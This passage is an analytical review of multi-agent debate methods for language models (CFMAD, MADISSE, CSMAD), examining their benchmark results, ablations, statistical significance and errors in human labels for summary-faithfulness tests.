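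That experiment did not test a full debate, because the models rated one answer at a time and neither argument responded to the other. But it suggests that just giving a judge arguments on both sides can make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. For CFMAD to improve on the model's first answer, the attacks, replies and comparison between debates must more than offset this effect.

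## What CFMAD's experiments found

CFMAD scored higher than every method Fang and colleagues compared it with, but many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Their most informative experiment removed the critic's attacks and the defenders' replies. The judge then had only the assigned justifications to read, and it did no better than a single chain of thought.

### Repeated errors in GPT-3.5

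Fang and colleagues first measured the problem they wanted to solve, which they call overconfidence. They ran four existing methods with GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA and on Hover, a set of claims that the model checks against evidence in the prompt. The methods were self-reflection, self-consistency, collaborative debate and self-contrast. In self-contrast, the model writes three prompts that approach the question from different angles, answers each one, and compares and revises the answers.

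Each method had its own rule for what counted as an overconfident error. The table gives each rule and the percentage of all wrong answers that met it.

| Method | Rule | CommonsenseQA | Hover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | The revised answer repeats the wrong first answer | 83.5 | 88.6 |
| Self-contrast | All three first answers are the same wrong answer | 64.8 | 64.4 |
| Collaborative debate | All three copies start with the same wrong answer | 54.4 | 76.5 |
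| Self-consistency | Six of seven samples give the same wrong answer | 39.7 | 52.3 |

Self-reflection is the only row in which the model sees its own earlier answer before giving the one that is counted. Clinging to that earlier answer could explain some of the errors, but the model can also keep a wrong answer because it reviews it and finds nothing wrong. In the other three rows, the answers come from separate conversations, so the figures show how often GPT-3.5 repeats an error but not why.

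Copies of a model may agree on a wrong answer because the model learned something false. On a true-or-false claim, three copies that are all wrong necessarily agree, because there is only one wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions, a model may prefer an option because of its place in the list. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of majority votes from 50% to 29%.

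The rows are also hard to compare with one another. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, all three of three samples will give it 22% of the time, and at least six of seven will give it 16% of the time. If the model gives that answer 90% of the time, the figures are 73% and 85%, so neither rule is always stricter. Fang and colleagues also used much more randomness in the model's word choice for self-consistency than for the other methods, which by itself makes repeated answers rarer.

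Newer models still repeat their errors. Althoubi measured how often two independently drawn wrong answers to the same question match, using Qwen3 models with extended reasoning switched on or off. On GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test with four options, wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options would match a third of the time. The 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers matched 65% of the time without extended reasoning and 77% with it. The match rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, across five tests and two model sizes. Reasoning also reduced the average share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. Voting therefore has fewer errors left to correct, but those that remain are more likely to win the vote.

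### CFMAD against five other methods

For the main comparison, Fang and colleagues used all 1,835 claims in Hover's validation set that take three steps of reasoning to check ("3-hop") and all 1,039 that take four ("4-hop"). To save money, they drew only 300 random questions each from BoolQ, CosmosQA and CommonsenseQA. BoolQ questions come with a Wikipedia paragraph, CosmosQA's four-option questions require inferences beyond a given passage, and CommonsenseQA questions have no passage. The scores below are macro-F1 for Hover and BoolQ and accuracy for the other two, all multiplied by 100.

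| Method | Hover 3-hop | Hover 4-hop | BoolQ | CosmosQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 61.1 | 58.9 | 77.7 | 78.3 | 74.7 |
| Self-reflection | 59.9 | 58.1 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 75.7 |
| Self-consistency | 63.4 | 60.4 | 80.3 | 80.7 | 77.3 |
| Collaborative debate | 64.8 | 60.7 | 80.2 | 79.3 | 77.0 |
| Self-contrast | 63.6 | 61.8 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 76.3 |
| CFMAD | 67.6 | 63.6 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 79.3 |

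CFMAD scored highest in every column of the results table. On CommonsenseQA it answered 238 questions correctly, compared with 232 for self-consistency, the next best method. On CosmosQA it answered 248 correctly, compared with 244 for self-contrast.

A different draw of 300 questions could easily have changed these leads. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. A score s on n questions then has a standard error of

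√(s(1 − s) ÷ n).

CFMAD's standard error on CommonsenseQA is 2.3 points, so the 95% margin is about 4.6 points either way. If the two methods had answered different questions, the standard error of the gap between them would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 3.4 points. The 95% margin on the gap would then be 6.6 points, more than three times the 2-point lead.

That calculation is too pessimistic, because both methods answered the same questions and many of the same ones were probably hard for both. A paired comparison accounts for this by using the difference on each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. By this rule, CFMAD's lead on CommonsenseQA is still less than one standard error.

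McNemar's exact test compares two methods using only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, where a new method corrects 8 of the old method's errors but gets 1 problem wrong that the old method got right. The test ignores the other 11. If the methods were equally good, each of the nine problems would be equally likely to favor either method, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would occur about 4% of the time.

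Fang and colleagues do not report these splits, but the totals limit what they could be. The six-question lead on CommonsenseQA would pass the usual 5% threshold only if CFMAD corrected six of self-consistency's errors and introduced none. If it corrected seven and introduced one, equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven 7% of the time. Wang's rule suggests that the two methods disagreed on about 50 questions, perhaps 28 to 22, and equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven almost half the time. On CosmosQA no split could pass the threshold, since even four corrections and no new errors would have a probability of 12.5%. A two-point lead would need about 1,600 questions to reach significance under Wang's rule.

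The Hover results are stronger evidence because the sets are larger. Macro-F1's margin of error has no equally simple formula, but if the score behaves roughly like accuracy, the paired margin is about 2.1 points on the 3-hop claims and 2.9 on the 4-hop claims. CFMAD led the runner-up by 2.8 points on the 3-hop claims, which is more than the margin, and by 1.8 on the 4-hop claims, which is less. With the two sets pooled, CFMAD leads collaborative debate by just under 3 points and self-contrast by just over 3, with a margin of about 1.7, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Hover is also the most direct test of assigned stances, because "true" and "false" both have a defender on every claim. Scores were still low, given that random guessing would score about 50.

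The comparison with self-consistency was unequal. By the paper's token counts, one CFMAD debate used about as many tokens as 24 self-consistency samples, but Fang and colleagues used seven. More samples would not fix an error the model nearly always repeats, but they could settle questions where the seven votes were close.

### Open-ended tasks and Llama models

Fang and colleagues ran six further tests. Four used open-ended tasks: three were sets of math word problems, and the fourth was CommonMT, a translation test scored by similarity to a reference translation. The other two repeated CommonsenseQA with small open models from Meta. The table compares CFMAD with the best other method on each test.

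| Test | Best other method | CFMAD |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 85.7, collaborative debate | 87.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 81.7, self-consistency | 83.0 |
| MultiArith (mathematics) | 98.0, self-consistency | 98.4 |
| CommonMT (translation) | 71.8, collaborative debate | 72.0 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama 2 7B | 62.3, self-consistency and self-contrast | 63.7 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama 3 8B | 76.0, self-contrast | 77.0 |

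None of these leads is larger than 1.4 points, and Fang and colleagues give no sample sizes for them. Still, CFMAD came first in all eleven comparisons, including the five in the main table, which would be surprising if it had no advantage. Part of that advantage could come from tuning. Fang and colleagues chose two defenders and one round of debate after trying other settings on questions from CosmosQA and CommonsenseQA, two of the datasets they then used to compare the methods.

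On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 75.7 with a single chain of thought, 81.7 with a vote among seven answers and 83.0 with CFMAD. Voting therefore achieved about four-fifths of CFMAD's gain with much less computation. On Hover, voting achieved only about a third of the gain. Debate therefore seems to have added most when the model had to compare a claim with a text, rather than work out an answer it could reach in several independent ways.

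### How often the right answer had a defender

CFMAD chooses its second candidate answer at random, which puts a ceiling on its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The ceiling depends on p, the probability that the model's favourite answer is right, which Fang and colleagues do not report. Three chains of thought decide the favourite, so p should lie between the accuracy of one chain of thought and that of a vote among seven. On CommonsenseQA, those accuracies are 74.7% and 77.3%, which put the ceiling between 81.0% and 83.0%. CFMAD scored 79.3%. The same assumption gives a ceiling of 85.5% to 87.1% on CosmosQA, where CFMAD scored 82.7%.

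These scores are remarkably close to their ceilings. With the lower value of p for CommonsenseQA, the favourite would be right on 224 of the 300 questions, and the random draw would add the right answer on about 19 of the other 76. To reach 238, the judge would have to choose correctly in 98% of the debates that included the right answer, or in 96% with the higher value of p. On Hover, where the right answer is always present, the judge chose correctly only about two-thirds of the time.

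Hover's claims are harder, which must account for much of the difference. The judge could also choose an option that nobody defended, and a defender who conceded could point the judge towards one. Luck in the draw matters too, since the 19 added answers could easily have been 23. The set-up is also somewhat unclear. In describing their test of different numbers of defenders, Fang and colleagues write that the right answer has to be among the candidates, but the procedure they then describe only makes this likely. If they did guarantee it, the ceiling would not apply, and the scores would be better than a user who doesn't know the answers could expect.

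Adding defenders raises the maximum possible accuracy, because the right answer is more likely to have one. With p at 0.747, the right answer on CommonsenseQA has a defender 81% of the time with two defenders, 87% with three, 94% with four and always with five. But in Fang and colleagues' test, accuracy fell as the number of defenders rose from two to five, and they suspect that many wrong stances confuse the model. The test used only 100 questions from each dataset, so the margin of error is about 8 points. It may be larger, since Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard formula usually understates the uncertainty of small tests. If the decline is real, it counts against the idea that a model improves by examining every possible answer, because the harm from the extra wrong cases outweighed the benefit of the extra right ones.

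Even with two defenders, a weak judge can fail to pick the right answer from a good set of candidates. If Llama 2 7B's top answer was right about 62% of the time, as its self-consistency score suggests, the right answer had a defender on about 72% of questions. CFMAD scored 63.7 with that model, so it gained little from the extra answers.

### What the judge could do without the debate

The best evidence on why CFMAD works comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method. Fang and colleagues kept the two assigned justifications and the judge but removed or replaced the step between them, in which a critic attacks and a defender replies. In one version, the judge read only the justifications. In another, the model reviewed each justification by self-reflection. The third version used three rounds of collaborative debate. Each version answered 300 questions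 per dataset. On CosmosQA and CommonsenseQA, these were the same questions as in the main comparison, so the table repeats the chain-of-thought scores.

| Version | Hover 3-hop | CosmosQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CFMAD | 68.2 | 82.7 | 79.3 |
| Justifications only | 60.3 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| Justifications with self-reflection | 60.6 | 78.0 | 76.0 |
| Justifications with collaborative debate | 62.2 | 67.7 | 72.0 |
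| Chain of thought, no judge | not reported | 78.3 | 74.7 |

With only the justifications, the judge got 229 CosmosQA questions right, six fewer than plain chain of thought, and 225 CommonsenseQA questions right, one more. Both differences are well within the margin of error. Making the model argue for an answer it might not have considered did not, by itself, improve its accuracy. This counts against the explanation Fang and colleagues emphasize, that preset stances help by overriding the model's biases. It fits Palta and colleagues' finding that models had more trouble telling right answers from wrong ones after reading arguments on both sides.

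With the attack and reply added, CFMAD answered 19 more questions correctly on CosmosQA and 13 more on CommonsenseQA, and its score on Hover rose by 7.9 points. By Wang's rule, these gains are about three standard errors on Hover and CosmosQA and just under two on CommonsenseQA. They are larger than CFMAD's leads over its closest rivals in the main table.

The critic's instructions may explain the improvement. A model reviewing a justification may approve it, whereas the critic has to look for an objection. Extra text and computation are probably not the cause, since self-reflection also gave the judge a second look at each justification but added at most 1.7 points.

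Collaborative debate with assigned stances did worst on both multiple-choice sets. On CosmosQA it scored 67.7, more than ten points below a single chain of thought, while ordinary collaborative debate scored 79.3. A likely reason is that more copies start with a wrong answer. About three-quarters start with the right one on these datasets when they choose for themselves, but at least half start with a wrong one when the designer assigns two different answers. The usual request to consider the other copies' views then spreads the error. Gupta and colleagues similarly object that preset stances in general can introduce incorrect information. CFMAD introduces false arguments on purpose and relies on later steps to remove them.

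In their ablation, Fang and colleagues did not test a version in which a critic attacks the model's own unassigned answer, the model replies, and a judge decides. If that version had matched CFMAD, the benefit would come from the critic, and the model would not need to defend assigned answers. The judge might also have done better with only the justifications if its prompt had let it reason before giving a verdict.

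### When defenders gave way

Fang and colleagues also found that the two defenders in the debates on Hover ended up agreeing more than half the time, although both had instructions to hold their position. The judge decided the cases in which they still disagreed. The results in the table add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all claims.

| Outcome | 3-hop | 4-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Defender of the wrong answer gave way | 36.7 | 34.6 |
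| Defender of the right answer gave way | 20.2 | 23.5 |
| No agreement, and the judge was right | 28.9 | 26.9 |
| No agreement, and the judge was wrong | 14.2 | 15.0 |

Defenders of wrong answers conceded more often than defenders of right ones, by 16.5 percentage points on the 3-hop claims and 11.1 on the 4-hop claims. When there was no agreement, the judge was right about twice as often as it was wrong. Fang and colleagues take these results as support for their view that wrong answers are harder to defend and that the debates give the judge useful clues.

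But the defenders might also give way at the first objection, whatever the critic writes. GPT-3.5 gets more than half of these claims right without a debate, so a copy defending a wrong answer is usually arguing against the answer it would have given anyway, and could simply return to it. The right answer would then win more often without the debate adding anything.

When the two sides agreed, they were right on 64.5% of 3-hop claims and 59.6% of 4-hop claims. A single chain of thought had a macro-F1 of 61.1 on the full 3-hop set and 58.9 on the full 4-hop set, and its accuracy was at least that high because macro-F1 cannot exceed accuracy. Agreement reached under attack was therefore hardly more reliable than one ordinary answer. Defenders of right answers also conceded on more than a fifth of all claims.

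The judge seems to have corrected some of the wrong agreements. Accepting every agreement and having the judge decide only the remaining claims would give an accuracy of 65.6% on the 3-hop claims and 61.5% on the 4-hop claims. Full CFMAD, in which the judge reads every debate, must have scored at least 67.6% and 63.6%. The results may come from separate runs, but they suggest that a judge should read the debate even when the defenders agree.

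Fang and colleagues tested debates of up to five rounds on 100 questions per dataset. Accuracy fell in longer debates, and they suspect this is because the model drifted back to its own biases. The same drift could already affect the first reply. To find out, an experimenter could record the model's answer without an assigned stance, then compare only the defenders whose assigned answer contradicts it. If defenders of wrong answers still abandoned their answers more often than defenders of right ones, the critic's arguments would explain part of the difference.

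## Assigned stances for finding errors in summaries: MADISSE

CFMAD's best-supported gains came on Hover, where the model had to compare a claim with a text in the prompt. Checking a summary is a similar task, in which an evaluator decides whether the source document supports everything in the summary. Under the usual rule, one unsupported detail makes the whole summary unfaithful.

In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) built an assigned-stance debate for finding errors in summaries, called MADISSE ("Multi-Agent Debate with Initial Stance for Summary Evaluation"). It caught many more unfaithful summaries than the same kind of debate without assigned stances, but it also rejected many more faithful ones.

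### Why flawed summaries pass

Koupaee and colleagues argue that fluent writing leads model evaluators to miss errors. A fluent sentence in TofuEval, a set of dialogue summaries that supplied two of their four test sets, states that a city will provide a 10.4-acre parcel for housing. The source reports only a recommendation to approve a term sheet. The sentence gets the acreage and purpose right but presents a proposal as settled. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found this error in the sentence, which human annotators had marked as faithful.

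Some models miss most errors of this kind. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), models checked summaries sentence by sentence, and DeepSeek-V3 caught only 21.3% of the unfaithful sentences. Leniency varies widely between models. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged none of 1,000 summaries as hallucinated, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 25.5% of them. Human checks showed that GPT-5.2 was too lenient. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested evaluators on short highlights from hotel descriptions and reviews, and found that some models mark too many errors and others too few. A method that makes an evaluator stricter should therefore help some models more than others.

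### How the debate works

MADISSE uses four copies of one model as agents. It assigns two of them the stance that the summary is faithful and the other two the stance that it is unfaithful, regardless of what each would have concluded by itself. The agents give their reasons, read one another's arguments and may change sides. The debate lasts up to three rounds. If the agents still disagree, adjudicators, which are also models, decide.

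In the housing example, an agent that starts with the stance "faithful" might point out that the source mentions the parcel, its size and its purpose. An agent that starts with "unfaithful" has a reason to look for a difference, and might notice that nobody has approved the deal yet. Once it quotes the recommendation, the other agents can check the wording and change their stance.

Without assigned stances, all four copies might start on the same side, leaving nothing to debate. If each copy would call a particular flawed summary faithful 90% of the time, all four would do so 66% of the time (0.9⁴), even if they judged independently. Assigning stances guarantees that two copies start on each side.

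CFMAD instructs its defenders to hold their position, but MADISSE does not. Its designers instead plant each agent's stance in the chat history, as a line in which the agent has already called the summary faithful or unfaithful. This uses the choice-supportive bias that Kumaran and colleagues measured. An agent can still drop a planted stance, as Gemma usually did when Kumaran's team planted wrong answers in their even-number test. This is useful for MADISSE, provided that agents drop wrong stances more readily than right ones.

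When Fang and colleagues combined assigned justifications with collaborative debate, accuracy fell on multiple-choice questions, probably because GPT-3.5 already got most of them right by itself. Assigning stances can help more when an evaluator passes most flawed summaries, because it gives two of the four agents the correct stance on those summaries, which they might not have reached alone.

### Results with and without assigned stances

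Koupaee and colleagues scored the evaluators by balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares:

½ × (share of unfaithful summaries caught + share of faithful summaries passed).

Like macro-F1, it gives an evaluator no advantage for always choosing the more common answer. An evaluator that calls every summary faithful scores 50%, no matter how few are unfaithful.

The most informative comparison is with a version that keeps the debate but removes the assigned stances. The table gives balanced accuracy with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, and the share of summaries in each set that human annotators labelled unfaithful. MeetingBank contains summaries of council meetings, MediaSum of interviews, and CNN and XSum of news.

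| Test set | Unfaithful summaries | Debate without assigned stances | Debate with assigned stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeetingBank | 37% | 69.1 | 75.1 |
| MediaSum | 44% | 63.1 | 66.6 |
| CNN | 10% | 60.3 | 66.9 |
| XSum | 49% | 70.2 | 75.1 |

The gains range from 3.5 to 6.6 points. Both versions include a debate, so extra discussion alone cannot explain the gains. This is more direct evidence for assigned stances than Fang and colleagues provide, because their ablation lacked such a comparison.

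The result on XSum is less secure than the others. The error rates in Koupaee and colleagues' appendix imply a balanced accuracy of about 71.9 with assigned stances, instead of 75.1, which would reduce the gain from 4.9 points to 1.7. When they repeated the experiments with GPT-4o-mini, self-consistency beat MADISSE on XSum.

### More errors caught, more good summaries rejected

Balanced accuracy combines misses, where the evaluator passes an unfaithful summary, with false alarms, where it rejects a faithful one. The two may matter very differently to a user. On MeetingBank, assigning stances cut the miss rate from 58.2% to 26.5% but raised the false-alarm rate from 3.6% to 25.0%.

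The rule for judging summaries may explain much of this. An agent arguing that a summary is unfaithful needs only one unsupported detail, while an agent arguing that it is faithful has to defend every detail. Almost any summary leaves out a qualification or rewords something loosely, so the contest is uneven even though each side starts with two agents.

The next table applies MeetingBank's error rates to 1,000 summaries. The top two rows use MeetingBank's own share of unfaithful summaries, and the bottom two use the much smaller share in the CNN set.

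| Unfaithful summaries | Assigned stances | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 | No | 155 | 215 | 23 | 238 |
| 370 | Yes | 272 | 98 | 158 | 256 |
| 100 | No | 42 | 58 | 32 | 90 |
| 100 | Yes | 74 | 26 | 225 | 251 |

With 370 unfaithful summaries, the evaluator catches 117 more of them when stances are assigned, but it makes slightly more mistakes overall. Ordinary accuracy therefore falls from about 76% to 74%, even though balanced accuracy improves. With 100 unfaithful summaries, mistakes nearly triple, and three-quarters of the summaries it rejects are faithful.

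Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs. Let u be the share of summaries that are unfaithful. Assigning stances catches an extra 31.7% of the unfaithful summaries and wrongly rejects an extra 21.4% of the faithful ones. It reduces the total cost if one miss costs more than

(21.4 ÷ 31.7) × (1 − u) ÷ u

false alarms. At MeetingBank's 37%, a miss has to cost only about 1.2 times as much as a false alarm. At 10%, it has to cost about six times as much. If both mistakes cost the same, assigned stances pay off only when more than about 40% of summaries are unfaithful. A hospital might accept six needless checks to catch one false statement in a patient's record, but a news service that discards every rejected summary probably would not.

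Some of the gain in balanced accuracy may come simply from making the evaluator more willing to reject. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to say "yes", offers a way to check. Imagine that the evaluator has some degree of suspicion about each summary and rejects those above a threshold. If suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width for faithful and unfaithful summaries, the distance between the two curves is

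d′ = z(share of unfaithful summaries caught) − z(share of faithful summaries rejected),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. On MeetingBank, d′ is about 1.6 without assigned stances and 1.3 with them. By this measure, the assigned stances made the evaluator stricter but slightly worse at telling the two kinds of summary apart. Under the same assumptions, the debate without assigned stances could reach a balanced accuracy of about 79% just by lowering its threshold.

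Real suspicion may not be normally distributed, so the 79% is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that before adding assigned stances, a designer should try asking several copies for a verdict and rejecting the summary if any of them finds an error, which takes less compute. The designer could also trade misses against false alarms by changing the number of objections required, which a single final verdict doesn't allow.

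Models that reason before answering may already offer a better trade-off between catching errors and raising false alarms. In tests by Ding and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 caught 64.7% of unfaithful sentences, three times as many as DeepSeek-V3. R1's balanced accuracy of 79.3 implies that it wrongly rejected only about 6% of faithful sentences. GPT-5 caught 71.0% with a similar false-alarm rate. Neither model used debate. These figures are not directly comparable with MADISSE's, because Ding and colleagues checked single sentences and left out ambiguous ones. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage because it was one of the five models the researchers used to look for mistakes in the labels.

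### Mistakes in the human labels

A false alarm is a disagreement with a human label, and the label may be wrong. If MADISSE had rejected the otherwise faithful summary with the 10.4-acre parcel because of that sentence, its objection would have been correct, but the rejection would still have counted as a false alarm.

Zhang and colleagues looked for hidden errors like this in TofuEval by breaking each sentence into small claims and having five models check them. In 13.9% of the sentences that humans had labelled faithful, all five models agreed that at least one claim lacked support. The researchers reviewed ten of these sentences and confirmed an error in four. If the same proportion held for the rest, about 5.6% of the sentences labelled faithful would contain an error. A summary of three such sentences would then have about a 16% chance of containing at least one error, if errors are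 independent. Real errors could therefore account for a sizeable part of MADISSE's 25% false-alarm rate on MeetingBank, but this estimate deserves little weight because only ten sentences were reviewed.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on two other sets of news summaries. The study re-examined cases in which GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed with the original label. When both models found an error in a summary labelled faithful, the two human adjudicators sided with the models in 9 of 10 cases on one set and in all 34 on the other. The adjudicators had read the models' explanations first, which may have swayed them, because an objection that quotes a specific phrase is easy to accept even when the discrepancy is trivial.

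Other evidence suggests that human annotators were too strict. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, reviewed 1,749 examples from 14 collections, including all four that MADISSE used. They judged 6.7% to be mislabelled and another 9.1% to be ambiguous. Their review changed the MeetingBank sample from 50 supported and 50 unsupported statements to 56 supported, 33 unsupported and 11 ambiguous. In the CNN sample, the number of unsupported statements fell from 47 to 21.

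If many "unfaithful" labels are wrong, some of the errors that debate without assigned stances seemed to miss were not errors, and the benefit of catching more of them is smaller than it looks. The review by Seo and colleagues may itself be biased towards finding wrong "unfaithful" labels. Human reviewers saw only examples in which at least one of four models disputed the label, so errors that all four models overlooked stayed hidden. The labels are unreliable in both directions, and only rescoring MADISSE on corrected labels would show whether its advantage grows or shrinks.

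### When the agents still disagree

Some summaries have no clear label because their wording is ambiguous. Ding and colleagues cite a sentence about a factory that relocated "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports the sentence if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move. Two agents who read the date differently could argue for three rounds without either making a mistake.

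Koupaee and colleagues therefore treat ambiguity as a separate property of a summary. They found it in 131 of 770 summary sentences, or 17%. The share depends heavily on how ambiguity is defined. Ding and colleagues classed fewer than 1% of sentences as ambiguously worded, but placed another 9% in a separate group because checking them required outside knowledge. For instance, a source might say that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won a "green jacket", while the summary says he won the Masters. A reader who knows golf will see that these mean the same thing, but the source doesn't explain it.

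Persistent disagreement between the agents was a useful sign of ambiguity. A detector that used the debate arguments scored 71.4 at identifying ambiguous cases, compared with 52.0 for a baseline that sampled the model's answer repeatedly. Repeated sampling cannot reveal a second reading of the factory sentence if the model always reads it the same way. An agent that starts from the opposite stance has a reason to look for another reading, and its argument can show whether the dispute is over a fact or over what the sentence means.

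Disagreement is still an imperfect signal, because agents may also stay divided over a summary that is clearly wrong. Suppose a detector correctly classified 71.4% of both the ambiguous and the clear sentences. Among the 770 sentences, it would flag 94 of the 131 ambiguous ones and 183 of the 639 clear ones as ambiguous, so only about a third of its flags would be correct. This may be good enough to choose which summaries a person should read, especially if the person also gets the two competing arguments, but it would be a poor reason to reject a summary automatically.

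## Opposing claims and altered evidence in place of assigned beliefs

CFMAD and MADISSE give every agent the same question or summary and create disagreement by assigning sides. Three methods published in 2026 create disagreement by changing what the agents examine, without giving any agent a fixed answer to defend. In CSMAD, a second agent judges a contradictory claim. Multi-agent Undercover Gaming gives one agent an altered picture, and Dialectic-Med has an opponent search a medical image for evidence against a first diagnosis.

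### Judging a claim and its contradiction

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon designed CSMAD ("Contradictory Statement Multi-Agent Debate") as an alternative to CFMAD. They object that a preset stance forces a model to write false arguments, which can then mislead the judge. In CSMAD, the agents receive different claims but reach their own verdicts.

One example is the claim that chairs with cotton seats are durable. A model first writes a contradictory claim, such as that these chairs wear out fast. One agent decides whether the original claim is true, and an identical agent decides whether the contradictory one is. If one agent accepts its claim and the other rejects its own, the verdicts are consistent. If both accept, at least one of them is wrong, because a chair can't be durable and wear out fast. Each agent then reads the other's claim, verdict and reasons and reconsiders its own verdict,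 for up to two rounds. If the verdicts are still inconsistent, a judge decides whether the original claim is true.

If asked only about the original claim, a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would call the cotton chairs durable, and nothing in its answer would look wrong. Checking the opposing claim too would expose the mistake, because the model would accept both. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, cites a real case in which Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

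Rejecting both claims is a less reliable sign of error. The two rejections contradict each other only if one of the claims has to be true, and cotton chairs might be neither durable nor quick to wear out. Gupta and colleagues also use the example claim that the iPhone 16 has a battery capacity of 5,000 mAh. If the contradictory claim gives the capacity as 4,000 mAh and the real figure is something else, both agents are right to say "false". The debate could then lead one of them to abandon a correct verdict.

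Verdicts that fit together can also both be wrong. Suppose each agent is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so a pair of verdicts that fit is correct in 94% of cases (0.64 ÷ 0.68). But the agents are copies of one model, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. CSMAD can catch a model contradicting itself, but not a false belief that the model applies consistently. For example, if the model wrongly believes that cotton seats wear out fast, one agent will reject the true claim that they last, the other will accept the false claim that they wear out fast, and no debate will follow.

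Models seldom contradict themselves on simple logic. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) tested five commercial models, two of them at two reasoning settings, on 350 questions and their negations. In one pair, both questions stated that it was raining and that rain makes the ground wet, but one asked whether the ground was wet and the other whether it was not wet. The models answered both questions in a pair correctly 92% to 99% of the time. On Amazon's product claims, which are vaguer and depend on what the model remembers, CSMAD's agents failed to reach compatible verdicts in 32% of cases and needed the judge.

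### Making sure the second claim contradicts the first

If the second claim were that cotton seats stain easily, both claims could be true, so accepting both would reveal nothing. CSMAD therefore has the model write the contradictory claim both as a plain negation ("Chairs with cotton seats are not durable") and in free form, like the claim about wearing out fast. A small classifier trained to detect contradictions between sentences checks the free-form version. If that version fails, CSMAD uses the negation.

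Gupta and colleagues checked 300 examples by hand. Overall, 78.0% of the free-form claims correctly contradicted the original claim, but only 63.2% did when the original contained a precise number. After the check and the fallback to negations, 95.6% of the claims were correct.

Wording had a large effect on the results. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on BoolQ, CSMAD had a macro-F1 of 79.2 with only negations, 82.5 with only free-form claims, and 84.3 with the full procedure. Gupta and colleagues argue that a bare negation gives the model little to compare with the original. The claim that chairs wear out fast might lead a model to think about friction and tearing, while "not durable" makes it consider the same facts as "durable".

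Models may also give too little weight to the word "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) negated questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52% of the time. The open models they examined repeated their answers more often when they had been confident. However, these questions were open-ended, and Gu and Chen's results suggest that models handle negation much better when they only have to answer yes or no.

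### Amazon's rerun of CFMAD

Gupta and colleagues compared CSMAD with CFMAD and several other methods, which makes their paper the main test of CFMAD by a team other than its designers. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model. They rewrote BoolQ's questions as statements. SciFact contains scientific claims written by experts, which the models check against abstracts of research papers. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

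| Method | BoolQ, Claude | BoolQ, Qwen | SciFact, Claude | SciFact, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 75.2 | 63.2 | 68.5 | 53.8 |
| Self-contrast | 79.4 | 68.0 | 73.1 | 57.2 |
| Collaborative debate | 80.5 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 59.4 |
| CFMAD | 82.3 | 70.4 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| CSMAD | 84.3 | 75.2 | 77.6 | 64.7 |

CFMAD was the best existing method in three of the four columns. The exception was BoolQ with Qwen, where collaborative debate scored 0.9 points higher. These results support Fang and colleagues' ranking with newer models than the GPT-3.5 they used. CSMAD beat CFMAD in all four columns, by 2.0 points on both tests with Claude and by more than 4 points with Qwen.

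Gupta and colleagues had more reason to refine CSMAD, their own method, than rivals such as CFMAD, although they took the rivals' settings from the original papers. They report no error margins or test sizes for BoolQ and SciFact. By Wang's rule for paired comparisons, a 2-point lead on BoolQ would need about 1,400 questions to be significant. Gupta and colleagues also left out self-consistency, so the results don't show whether a simple majority vote would have done as well as any of the debates.

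The paper's claim that smaller models perform especially badly with assigned stances fits only some of the results. On BoolQ, switching from Claude to Qwen lowered CFMAD's score by 11.9 points and collaborative debate's by only 9.2, but it lowered the score of self-reflection, which assigns no stances, by 12.0. On SciFact, self-contrast had the largest drop, 15.9 points, compared with 15.1 for CFMAD. Gupta and colleagues also tested a debate with one agent for the claim and one against it. Its score dropped slightly more than CFMAD's on BoolQ and slightly less on SciFact.

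The results also do not show that preset stances held CFMAD back. When CSMAD used only negations, its agents could still choose their verdicts, but it scored 3.1 points below CFMAD on BoolQ. Free choice alone was therefore not enough to beat assigned stances, and CSMAD's advantage depended on the wording of the second claim. A direct test would keep CSMAD's contradictory claims but require each agent to defend the claim it receives.

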